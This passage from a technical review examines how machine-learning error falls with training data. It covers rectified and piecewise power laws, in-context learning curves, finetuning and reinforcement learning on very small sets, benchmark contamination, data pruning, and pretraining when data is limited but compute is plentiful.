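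The rectified law also fitted error curves for mathematics, and the ordinary law did not. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000 to 7.4 million computer-generated problems and measured the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems. They suggest that the rectified law fits because the models had already learned some mathematics in pretraining. That is plausible, but they fitted the law's four constants to only seven dataset sizes per curve. MATH also scores only the final answer, and all-or-nothing scoring can delay a power law even if the model learned no mathematics in pretraining. Measuring the cross-entropy on the same solutions would help to separate the two explanations.

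### Three causes of a downward bend

A learning curve can bend downward because the error cannot be worse than chance or because pretraining gave the model a head start. Neither is cliff-learning in the interesting sense, in which the curve bends because the method's prior matches the task so well that a certain number of examples nearly determines the answer.

| Cause | Where the curve starts | Slope after subtracting the floor | How to remove the bend |
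|---|---|---|---|
| Chance ceiling | At chance | Steepens to its late value | Measure error relative to chance |
| Head start | Better than chance | Steepens to its late value | Train the same model from scratch |
| Threshold | Often at chance | Becomes steeper than its late value | Break the match between prior and task |

**Chance ceiling.** A classifier with no examples guesses, so its error starts at the chance level c, while a power law would predict ever higher errors as data shrinks. Lin and colleagues credit several earlier papers with curve forms that join the guessing level to the power law, including *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). These forms were for models trained from scratch and needed extra constants. A simple way to build in the ceiling is to let a ratio follow the power law:

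(error − E)/(c − error) = A·n^(−α)

The ratio goes to infinity as the error approaches chance, so the ceiling no longer flattens the plot. If a curve that bends downward on ordinary log-log axes becomes straight when one plots this ratio, the ceiling is enough to explain the bend. Solving for the error gives

error = E + (c − E)·A/(A + n^α)

This is the rectified law with A in place of D_l. Wu and Wei's formula for safety probes is the case where α is 1. The same equation therefore describes both a model that starts at chance and one that starts with useful knowledge. We cannot tell which it is from a good fit, but we can by measuring performance before any finetuning.

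The ceiling also matters less as the error falls. On a ten-class task, chance error is 90%. Under this formula with no floor, the slope is 90% of α at 9% error and 95% of α at 4.5% error. If the CIFAR-10 curve of Wang and colleagues still bends noticeably over that range, the ceiling can't be the main reason.

**Head start.** The natural comparison is with a from-scratch model of the same design, trained on the same task. The two should be compared at equal loss, because with the same number of examples they are at different distances from the floor. In the worked example, the finetuned model reaches a loss of 2.5 at 10,000 examples with a slope of −0.15, and the from-scratch model reaches it at 40,000 with a slope of −0.30. The finetuned curve is half as steep, so its bend is only a delay. A finetuned curve that is clearly steeper than the from-scratch curve at the same loss needs another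 explanation.

The fit for the from-scratch exponent has to include the floor. Without it, the exponent is too small and could make an ordinary finetuning curve look like a cliff. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* supports using a power law as the baseline. For language models trained from scratch with a fixed number of parameters, the power law's average squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential's.

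**Threshold.** In Wang and colleagues' linear problem with five unknowns, least squares has an error of 1 − n/5 after n examples, which reaches zero at five. Guessing zero every time gives an error of 1, so the ratio that corrects for chance is error/(1 − error). For one to five examples, this ratio is 4, 1.5, 0.67, 0.25 and 0. Its curve still bends after the correction, and keeps steepening on log-log axes.

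With a less sudden threshold, the slope overshoots its final value. Once the floor is subtracted, a delayed power law steepens only until it reaches its final slope, whereas a cliff is steeper for a while than the power law that follows it. For this test, the next table gives the average slope of the error above the floor in Wang and colleagues' model of two round clouds of points in 10,000 dimensions, where a larger s means the clouds are further apart.

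| Training examples | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −0.13 | −1.03 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.44 | −1.32 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | −0.85 | −1.06 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | −0.98 | −1.01 |

Both curves start at chance and end with a slope of −1, but only the one with well-separated classes becomes steeper than that along the way. The test requires a reliable estimate of the error floor. If errors of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% follow a plain power law, subtracting a mistaken floor of 4% leaves 36%, 16%, 6% and 1%, which looks like a cliff.

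Changing the metric gives a more surprising result for the same model. The classifier's only task is to find the direction from one centre to the other. The squared sine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one is, for large d,

D₀/(D₀ + n), with D₀ = d/s²

where d is the number of dimensions. This is the rectified law with β = 1 and no floor, so its slope never gets steeper than −1, whatever the value of s. The overshoot appears only when the angle is converted into classification errors. If the clouds are far apart, few points lie near the boundary, and a modest improvement in direction removes most of the mistakes. The drop in errors is real and useful, but the classifier has not suddenly learned anything. In the linear problem, by contrast, the learned function itself becomes exact at five examples, so the threshold is there under any reasonable metric.

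The two-cloud model is the closest of the toy problems to a linear probe, so there is some doubt about which kind of cliff CLIP shows on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues plotted classification error, but one could also compare the probe's weights at each dataset size with the weights learned from all 50,000 images. If the weights approached their final values smoothly while the error fell sharply, well-separated classes would explain the cliff without a threshold in learning.

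The most convincing test is to change how well the prior matches the task and see whether the drop moves or disappears. In the linear problem, the drop comes when the number of examples equals the number of unknowns. In the wave problem, it disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on high frequencies. Nobody can count the unknowns that remain for a pretrained model on a real task, but researchers can vary the pretraining data or the task and keep everything else fixed.

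### A piecewise law for few-shot images

Image models have slow starts too. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, finetuned pretrained networks on 16 classification datasets and 10 object-detection datasets. On most of them, error fell slowly over the first few images per class and then followed a straight line on log-log axes. They describe this with a piecewise power law:

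log(error) = θ₁ + θ₂·log(n) + θ₃·log(n)², for n up to N

log(error) = θ₄ + θ₅·log(n), for n above N

N is the switching point. The two pieces must meet there with the same height and slope, which fixes θ₄ and θ₅ and leaves four free constants. If θ₃ is negative, the curve bends downward until N and then continues at the slope it has reached. For example, using base-10 logarithms with θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, θ₃ = −0.1 and N = 100, the slope falls from 0 at one image to −0.4 at 100 and stays there, so the error is 100% at one image, 79% at 10, 40% at 100 and 16% at 1,000.

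A few images per class rarely show where the bend ends, so Jain and colleagues trained a separate model on the learning curves of other datasets to predict that point, N. This reduced the average error of predictions from small datasets by 37% for classification and 33% for detection, compared with the ordinary power law. The ordinary law was still better on four of the 16 classification datasets, so the bend is common but not universal.

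The piecewise law also did better for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where a head start from pretraining cannot explain the curves. A head start probably doesn't explain the finetuned classifiers' curves either. A pretrained network has useful features, but its new output layer must still learn which class is which, so its error starts near chance. The chance ceiling is the simpler explanation for both sets of curves.

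The formula cannot represent a cliff that ends in a shallower power law, because the straight part always keeps the slope the curve has at N. If one of the datasets contained such a cliff, the fit would smooth it over or misplace N. The piecewise law's success therefore shows that downward bends are common in few-shot image data, but we cannot tell from the fit how many of them are more than delays.

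### Why Barnett could fit an ordinary power law

Barnett finetuned on even smaller datasets than Lin and colleagues and found no slow start. The model is probably part of the reason. It had 2.8 billion parameters and was pretrained on the Pile, a public text collection. On all three of Lin and colleagues' tasks, the ordinary law worked almost as well as the rectified one for some models, including the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT, which was also pretrained on the Pile. Barnett's model also didn't have to learn a new kind of task, since it predicted the next token both before and during finetuning.

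Some of Barnett's curves are also too flat to show much about their shape. According to the fitted constants, the fully pretrained model's loss on the mathematics papers falls by about 2% between the smallest and largest finetuning sets, from 1.94 to 1.89. Almost any smooth formula could fit that. The loss falls by 14% on the company emails and by 34% on the invented encyclopedia, from 2.51 to 1.65, so only the encyclopedia is a demanding test.

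Barnett tried many other formulas and found none substantially better. But he chose candidates that met at least some of four conditions, two of which require a power law in the amount of finetuning data, so his search favoured such laws. The exact form of his law replaces f, the amount of finetuning data, with f + 1, a head start of one unit. At f = 10, this makes the part of the loss above the floor only 9% less steep, which is too little to produce a visible slow start.

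It is also unclear how small the datasets were. Barnett gives their sizes in tokens in one place and in "data points" in others. If a data point was a passage of 256 tokens, the longest the training setup allowed, the largest set had about 280,000 tokens instead of 1,100. His estimate of the total compute fits the smaller figure better.

The encyclopedia result is hard to explain as a head start. If pretraining had moved the model far along the same learning curve, the first thousand tokens should have made little difference, but they removed a third of the loss. In Barnett's law, pretraining instead lowers the whole finetuning curve without delaying it. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* reports the same pattern for images, where ImageNet error fell in a straight line on log-log axes however much pretraining the network had received. The encyclopedia loss probably fell so early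 because pretraining had taught the model English but none of the invented facts, so it had hardly any head start on the part of the loss that finetuning could still reduce.

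## Learning from prompts and from very small training sets

A thousand tokens, the size of Barnett's larger finetuning sets, would also fit easily into a prompt, where a language model can use examples without changing its weights. In-context learning is therefore a natural place to check whether current models improve steeply with a handful of examples. Most of the measured in-context learning curves rise quickly over the first examples and then level off, and some fall again.

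### What 300 characters might be worth to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues used their law of effective data transferred to estimate how much a few examples would help a model the size of GPT-3. The law gives no transfer for an empty finetuning set, so they used one character to approximate zero. At that point, pretraining on text is equivalent to training from scratch on 3.7×10^8 characters of Python. Another 300 characters of finetuning data multiply this effective data by 2.8, adding about 670 million characters. If half the pretraining data is code in other languages, the effective data starts at 4.1×10^9 characters and the same 300 characters multiply it by 1.7.

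They call the estimate speculative. It extends the law by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in the amount of data, and it treats examples in a prompt as equivalent to finetuning data. They had also expected adding code to raise few-shot transfer more than tenfold, but at 300 characters the mix of text and code is worth only about 6.7 times as much as text alone.

The factor of 2.8 is 300^0.18, so it is the same for every model size, but it depends on the choice of starting point. If ten characters had stood in for zero, the factor would have been 1.8. The gain is also modest, and the 670 million looks impressive because the head start is so large. If Python followed the data exponent of 0.37 that fits ordinary text, 2.8 times the effective data would remove about 31% of the loss that comes from having too little data.

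### Number series and power laws

The clearest power laws for learning from prompts come from series of numbers. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) gave LLaMA-13b, a model trained on text, up to about 1,000 steps of a simulated system and compared its probabilities for the next number with the true ones. In one experiment, the series jumped between four states with randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had 12 unknown numbers to estimate. The model cannot have memorised these series, because there are far more possible series than tokens in its training data.

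For most systems, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of steps in the prompt. For two kinds of random walk, it levelled off after about 100 steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the walks drifting away from the range of values already seen. On the four-state series, the curve resembled that of a simple program that counts how often each state follows another. Pretraining apparently gave the model a suitable way to use the data, but the model still needed about as much data as the counting program. A larger model, LLaMA-70b, had a lower loss on some systems but the same kind of curve.

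*Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports power laws on artificial tasks. As the number of examples grew, the error fell with an exponent of 0.98 for linear functions, 0.51 for linear functions in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees. So a model can learn from a prompt at very different rates depending on the task, without any abrupt change in error.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

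Most studies of more practical tasks report accuracy at several prompt sizes without fitting a law. The largest gains often come from examples that show the model which answers are possible. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, adapted to read 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised its average accuracy across five classification datasets by 36.8 percentage points.

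The table shows the smallest number of examples tested that gave at least 95% of the model's best accuracy. The last column shows that number divided by the number of labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Examples needed | Examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 75 | 12.5 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 500 | 10.0 |
| NLU | 68 | 500 | 7.4 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 750 | 9.7 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 1,000 | 6.6 |

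The total number of examples needed varies 13-fold, but the number per label varies only about twofold. Ten examples can cover at most ten of Clinic-150's 151 labels, so the model must infer how the rest are used without examples. The same effect explains some of the bend in the CIFAR-10 curve. Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation here, because halving the number of labels did not always reduce the number of examples needed.

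Bertsch and colleagues think that the model mostly looks up similar examples rather than combining them all into a rule. With 500 examples from Banking-77, its accuracy was 80.0%. When they let each block of 50 examples draw on only a few other blocks, but still let the question at the end draw on everything, accuracy fell only to 77.5%. If they are right, in-context learning on these tasks resembles the nearest-neighbour method, which improved along a slow power law in the toy problems of *Cliff-Learning*.

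They also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples. The performance of both levelled off early, and part of their improvement came from giving fewer answers that were not valid labels. A better model may well need fewer examples on this dataset, but levelling off early also leaves less of the learning curve to measure.

Other researchers found that accuracy eventually falls as examples are added. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of four small models rose and then declined, and two models built for very long prompts got sharply worse beyond 900 examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 76% to 73% on a set of science questions when the prompt grew from 256 to 512 examples. That drop could be chance if the test has only a few hundred questions, but the sharp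 decline beyond 900 examples is harder to attribute to chance. Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant decline on their datasets, but they allowed only valid labels as answers and averaged over ten random orders of the examples, which may have hidden some of the loss in accuracy.

The order of examples in a prompt affects accuracy, though it would not affect an ideal learner. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. If accuracy declines as examples are added, the cause is probably a similar limitation in how models handle long prompts. A power law with a floor cannot describe such a decline.

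With very few examples, the gains also depend on the model. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on calculations with dates and clock times. Without examples, a Llama model failed to produce usable answers. It scored 36.8% with two examples and 42.2% with eight, so the first two helped far more than the next six. Between four and eight examples, Phi-4 improved from 41.0% to 46.4%, while Mistral barely changed, from 36.0% to 35.8%.

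### How choosing a known task can produce a cliff

In-context learning can have a steeper learning curve than any power law when a model has learned many tasks in pretraining and only has to identify which one applies to the prompt. Each example then shifts the odds between the candidate tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this as a choice between two concepts, with log odds that grow in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant below 1.

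In the next table, α is 0.5 and the model starts out biased toward the wrong task, so the log odds of the right task are √N − 5.

| Examples | Log of the odds | Probability on the wrong task | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 98.2% | |
| 4 | −3 | 95.3% | 1.03 times |
| 16 | −1 | 73.1% | 1.3 times |
| 64 | 3 | 4.7% | 15 times |
| 256 | 11 | 0.002% | 2,800 times |

This is a cliff by any definition, even though the evidence grows smoothly, with each new example adding slightly less than the last. As in the model of two round clouds of points, the drop appears when a smooth quantity is converted into an error probability.

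The cliff appears only if the right task is among the candidates. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one task out of a million, but learning a new function with a thousand unknowns generally takes about a thousand measurements. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that models can learn efficiently from prompts if the pretraining data is a mixture of tasks, and concluded that such learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses the term "true" in-context learning only for tasks absent from pretraining.

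Results on unfamiliar tasks are much less impressive. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine formal problems such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, the largest numbers tested. On half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours beat the models' average. Pretraining evidently gave little advantage when the task used made-up symbols and the prompt contained all the useful information.

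*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could infer hidden functions from 4 to 2,048 input-output pairs. Most models stopped improving by 256 pairs, often well short of the longest prompt they could read. The best model got fewer than 70% of the answers right. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 17.4% with no examples and 19.4% with either 8 or 64. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% and then dropped sharply after 128 examples.

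New material can still help a great deal. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 long contexts about things absent from pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models. The average was only 11.8% on tasks that involved finding laws in data or working through simulations. Stronger models have appeared since. The results cover only performance with and without the context, so they do not show how quickly the models learned.

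### A thousand worked solutions

Training on very small sets has produced larger gains than prompting. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions written by a Google model. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finetuned the same model on 817 problems. Both papers tested their finetuned models on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

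| Work | Training examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| *LIMO* | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% |

The two starting scores belong to the same model, so different test settings can evidently move the result by ten points, and the gap between the two final scores means little. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their score to 56.7% by making the model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped.

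They had selected their 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. The curve must therefore be nearly flat beyond 1,000 well-chosen examples, with most of the improvement coming before that point, but neither study measured the curve from the first example onward.

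"A thousand examples" also understates the data. Each solution is thousands of tokens long, so the model trained on several million tokens, and the best problems were chosen from a much larger pool. The solutions came from a model that had already learned to reason at length, which makes them far more informative than a thousand final answers alone.

*LIMO* contains a good test of how much depends on pretraining. Ye and colleagues finetuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples, and it reached only about 10% on AIME 2024, more than 45 points below the newer model. The difference must come from what the newer model had learned before, which includes a great deal of mathematics.

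### One problem and random rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. The model wrote many solutions to the problem, and reinforcement learning made the ones that ended in the right answer more likely. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score.

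Much of this gain came from correcting the format of the answers. Wang's group estimated that 8.6 of the 37.6 points came from other improvements. Across six tests, the average rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, and 7.0 points of that rise were not due to format. A 7-point gain from one problem is still remarkable, but much smaller than the headline gain. The horizontal axis again leaves out the thousands of its own attempts that the model practised on.

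In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, by rewarding its answers at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from them.

Their explanation is that the training method strengthens behaviors the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short computer program as part of its reasoning, which tends to lead to correct answers. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing such a program rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this useful behavior, improved little or not at all with the same training. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions about small training sets from Qwen models alone.

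The model may also have seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems published after its release. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not.

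This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in the pretraining data, and it weakens any claim based on them about learning from one example. The evidence against *s1* and *LIMO* is less direct. AIME 2024 was public months before the release of Qwen2.5, so contamination is possible, but the MATH-500 test does not establish it. Memorised answers would also not explain why carefully selected examples worked better than random ones.

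### Bringing out an ability and learning a new one

A training set can improve a model's score by making it use an ability more reliably, or by giving it an ability it lacked. A single score does not distinguish these two effects. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 10% of its attempts. In 64 independent attempts at one such problem, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate to 70%, the score with one attempt improves sevenfold, although the model could already find the solution.

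In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models repeated attempts at each problem. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from. With many attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. After training, the models concentrated on solutions the original models could already find, and they no longer produced some others. The models were trained on ordinary datasets rather than tiny ones, but the result suggests that even these much larger sets of problems can mainly bring out existing abilities.

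The difference between teaching a model a solution and drawing out one it already had is a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in principle every solution is already there. But if the model would need a trillion attempts to produce a solution, training that makes the solution likely has taught the model something by any useful standard. In practice, the distinction depends on how rarely the model produced successful solutions before training.

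This explains how training on one problem can have such a large effect. A problem and its answer contain far too little information to specify how to do algebra, but they can be enough to shift a model from one familiar way of working to another. The model is choosing a task it already knows, as it does from a prompt, except that the change is stored in the weights. The resulting learning curve can be very steep. Its steepness is good evidence about what pretraining supplied, but we can infer little from it about how many examples the model would need for something that pretraining had not prepared it to do.

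### Unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to that second question. Its predecessors were sets of static puzzles, which researchers have also tried to solve with small networks trained from scratch. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, like simple video games, that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, so memorised answers help little. Humans can solve all of the environments.

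The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best model at release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models.

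Current models can therefore do well in environments designed to be new to them, contrary to what the scores from March suggested. But the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% compares different models by release date, each with its own pretraining and further training, so it is not a learning curve. Developers may also have trained the later models on similar games once the format was public. A later model might do better because it learns more from each action, or because it starts with better guesses about how such games work.

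Separating these explanations would require plotting each model's performance in a new environment after 10, 100 and 1,000 actions, with its weights fixed. If a later model's curve started higher but had the same slope, pretraining would have given it a head start. If both models started near zero and the later one then improved much faster, it would have become better at learning from experience. The harness would also have to stay the same. Astra's two scores differ even though its weights did not change, and a model that loses track of its earlier attempts cannot learn much from them.

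## Attempts to learn steeply from scratch

The steep curves on realistic tasks all came from pretrained models. Wang and colleagues' wave-learning network had a cliff without pretraining, but only because its penalty encoded the form of the answer. Other researchers have started from random initial weights and tried to learn more from limited data by selecting the training examples, using far more compute on each one, or building helpful structure into a small network.

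These papers often report the result as a reduction in data, such as "five times less data", which need not change the slope. Suppose an ordinary model's loss above the floor falls as D^(−0.2), and a better method needs only a fifth of the data to reach the same loss. Its loss above the floor is then 28% lower at every dataset size, but the exponent is still 0.2. The curve gets steeper only if the reduction grows with the dataset. For example, the exponent would be 0.3 if the better method matched the ordinary model's loss on 5 million examples with 1 million (5 times less data), and its loss on 5 billion with 100 million (50 times less).

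### Training on the most informative examples

When error follows a power law, most late examples add little, because the model would already have gotten them right. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied data pruning, in which a researcher scores every example in a large pool, discards the less useful ones, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

Their theory is about perceptrons, which sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels the pool of examples. A "probe" trains briefly on the pool, and its weighted sums indicate how close each example lies to the boundary between the classes. A "student" then trains on the fraction f of examples closest to the boundary, which are the hardest.

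With randomly chosen examples, the student's error eventually falls as 1/n. If f stays fixed as the pool grows, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/n. But if f shrinks as the pool grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially in the number of examples kept, which appears on log-log axes as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

A simpler problem shows that the gain comes from the size of the pool from which the examples are chosen. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether a number is above an unknown cut-off. With P random labelled numbers, the best guess for the cut-off is halfway between the closest number on each side. This guess misses by about 1/(2P) on average, so a thousand labels give an error of about 0.05%. Discarding the other 998 examples doesn't change the guess, so two examples can give an arbitrarily small error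 if the pool is large enough. The error follows an ordinary power law in the size of the pool, with exponent 1, even though the improvement looks unlimited when measured against the number of examples kept.

Wang and colleagues make this objection to pruning in general. Pruning saves compute but does not reduce the total data required, because it needs the large pool to select from. The perceptron theory supports this objection. A yes-or-no label carries at most 0.69 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), yet under the best pruning each example supplies 1 nat. The extra information must come from the selection, which uses what the probe has already learned from the pool.

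Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory by training ResNet image networks from scratch on pruned subsets of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On all three, error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept when they pruned larger pools more heavily. For SVHN, they subtracted an error floor of 1.1% before plotting, which can exaggerate a downward bend, but they did the same for the unpruned curve, so comparing the two is still informative.

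Pruning this heavily requires an accurate score. In the theory, if the probe's weights point 10° away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Once pruning reaches the limit, the improvement changes from exponential to a power law. On ImageNet, even with the best scores, a network needs about 80% of the images to match full training. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning generally fails when 30% or less of the data remains, and so cannot beat the power law.

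Pruning is also least useful when the pool of examples is small, which is where finetuned models learn most steeply. Training on the hardest examples then gives worse results than training on a random sample, because the model has not yet learned the basics. Keeping the easiest examples works better. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, pruning alone did not do meaningfully better than ordinary training from scratch. Pruning combined with pretraining showed a clearer cliff, but a linear probe on a stronger pretrained model still beat it.

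A learner can do better with active learning, in which it chooses examples before anyone labels them. In the cut-off problem, it could ask for the label of the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeat. Ten labels would give an error of about 0.02%, less than half the error from a thousand random ones. Wang and colleagues think that active learning or reinforcement learning could improve the scaling with data. Active learning would help less with language modelling, where the next word of a text already provides the label without extra labelling.

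### Repeating the same text with more compute

Developers who have plenty of compute but little text can train on the same text many times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank rapidly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. With ordinary settings, making too many passes over the data or using too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each.

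They improved on this by increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, larger models were always better. They also used ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models.

| Method | Lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with passes and size tuned | 3.75 | |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
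| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two losses are estimates for infinitely large models, and the last one also assumes infinitely many models. With only the models that were actually trained, the savings were 2.09 and 3.75 times.

Ensembles may help because a single model tends to learn one of several features that would predict the answer, while separately trained models learn different ones. The best ensemble members were trained for more passes over the data and with less weight decay than the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging seems to have removed much of the harm. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained partly on text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the improvement.

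To find out whether the slope had changed, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law with a floor to each of the three methods. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96, so the data saving appears to be nearly a constant factor. Even if the floors were equal and the exponents were 0.24 for the best method and 0.23 for ordinary training, a thousand times more data would increase the saving by only about a third.

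But they fitted three constants to the losses at only four dataset sizes, and for the better methods each of those losses is itself an extrapolation. The fits are good enough to make a large change in slope unlikely over this range, but not to rule out a moderate one.

One slope, that of loss against model size, did become steeper with strong weight decay. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters. That is an exponent close to 1, compared with about 0.35 for parameters in Chinchilla. Extra parameters therefore brought the model more quickly to the best loss that 200 million tokens allowed, but this does not mean that each new token helped more.

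Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text, but in that experiment they started from a pretrained Llama model. The comparison also used the original training settings for the larger dataset, and part of the gain came from better settings alone.

### Later savings and their limits

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added another method to strong weight decay. The models learned to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. With 200 to 400 million tokens, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The gain grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models memorise more.

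They also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Earlier papers had reported that these models learn more from limited text than standard models do. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for a standard model. Strong weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the standard model. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the model's true loss, so the standard model may not be better, but most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned standard models.

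For infinitely large models with strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues fitted the learning curve

loss = 0.306 + 2.249·U^(−0.125)

where U is the number of different tokens in billions. The exponent is about half of Kim and colleagues' and the floor is far lower, although both groups used text from the same collection. Yet at 200 million tokens, the two fits give log-log slopes of about −0.11 and −0.10. The groups measured almost equally steep curves and divided the slope differently between exponent and floor. A different exponent in a new paper is therefore poor evidence that a method learns more steeply, unless the same analysis covers the ordinary method too.

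The largest savings come from the NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest with a fixed set of 100 million tokens and no limit on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) announced a tenfold saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) improved on this by keeping many copies of a model from a few long runs. They trained each copy partly to imitate the one before it, then chose how much weight each would get in the final average.

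The contest measures savings against a reference curve for ordinary models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies this curve to several results from *q0*, all with 100 million tokens. The figures for one and four passes are calculated the same way as the others.

| Method | Total passes | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 4.732 | |
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
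| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 times |
| *q0* | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 times |
| *q0* | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

A single pass with the newer model already gives a 2.3-fold saving, so part of the headline figure comes from the model and its training settings, or from a weak reference, rather than from repetition or ensembles. The returns also diminish quickly, with the loss falling by only 0.016 between 256 and 960 passes. The saving still rises from 12.0-fold to 12.9-fold because the reference curve is so flat there that even a small drop in loss corresponds to many millions of tokens.

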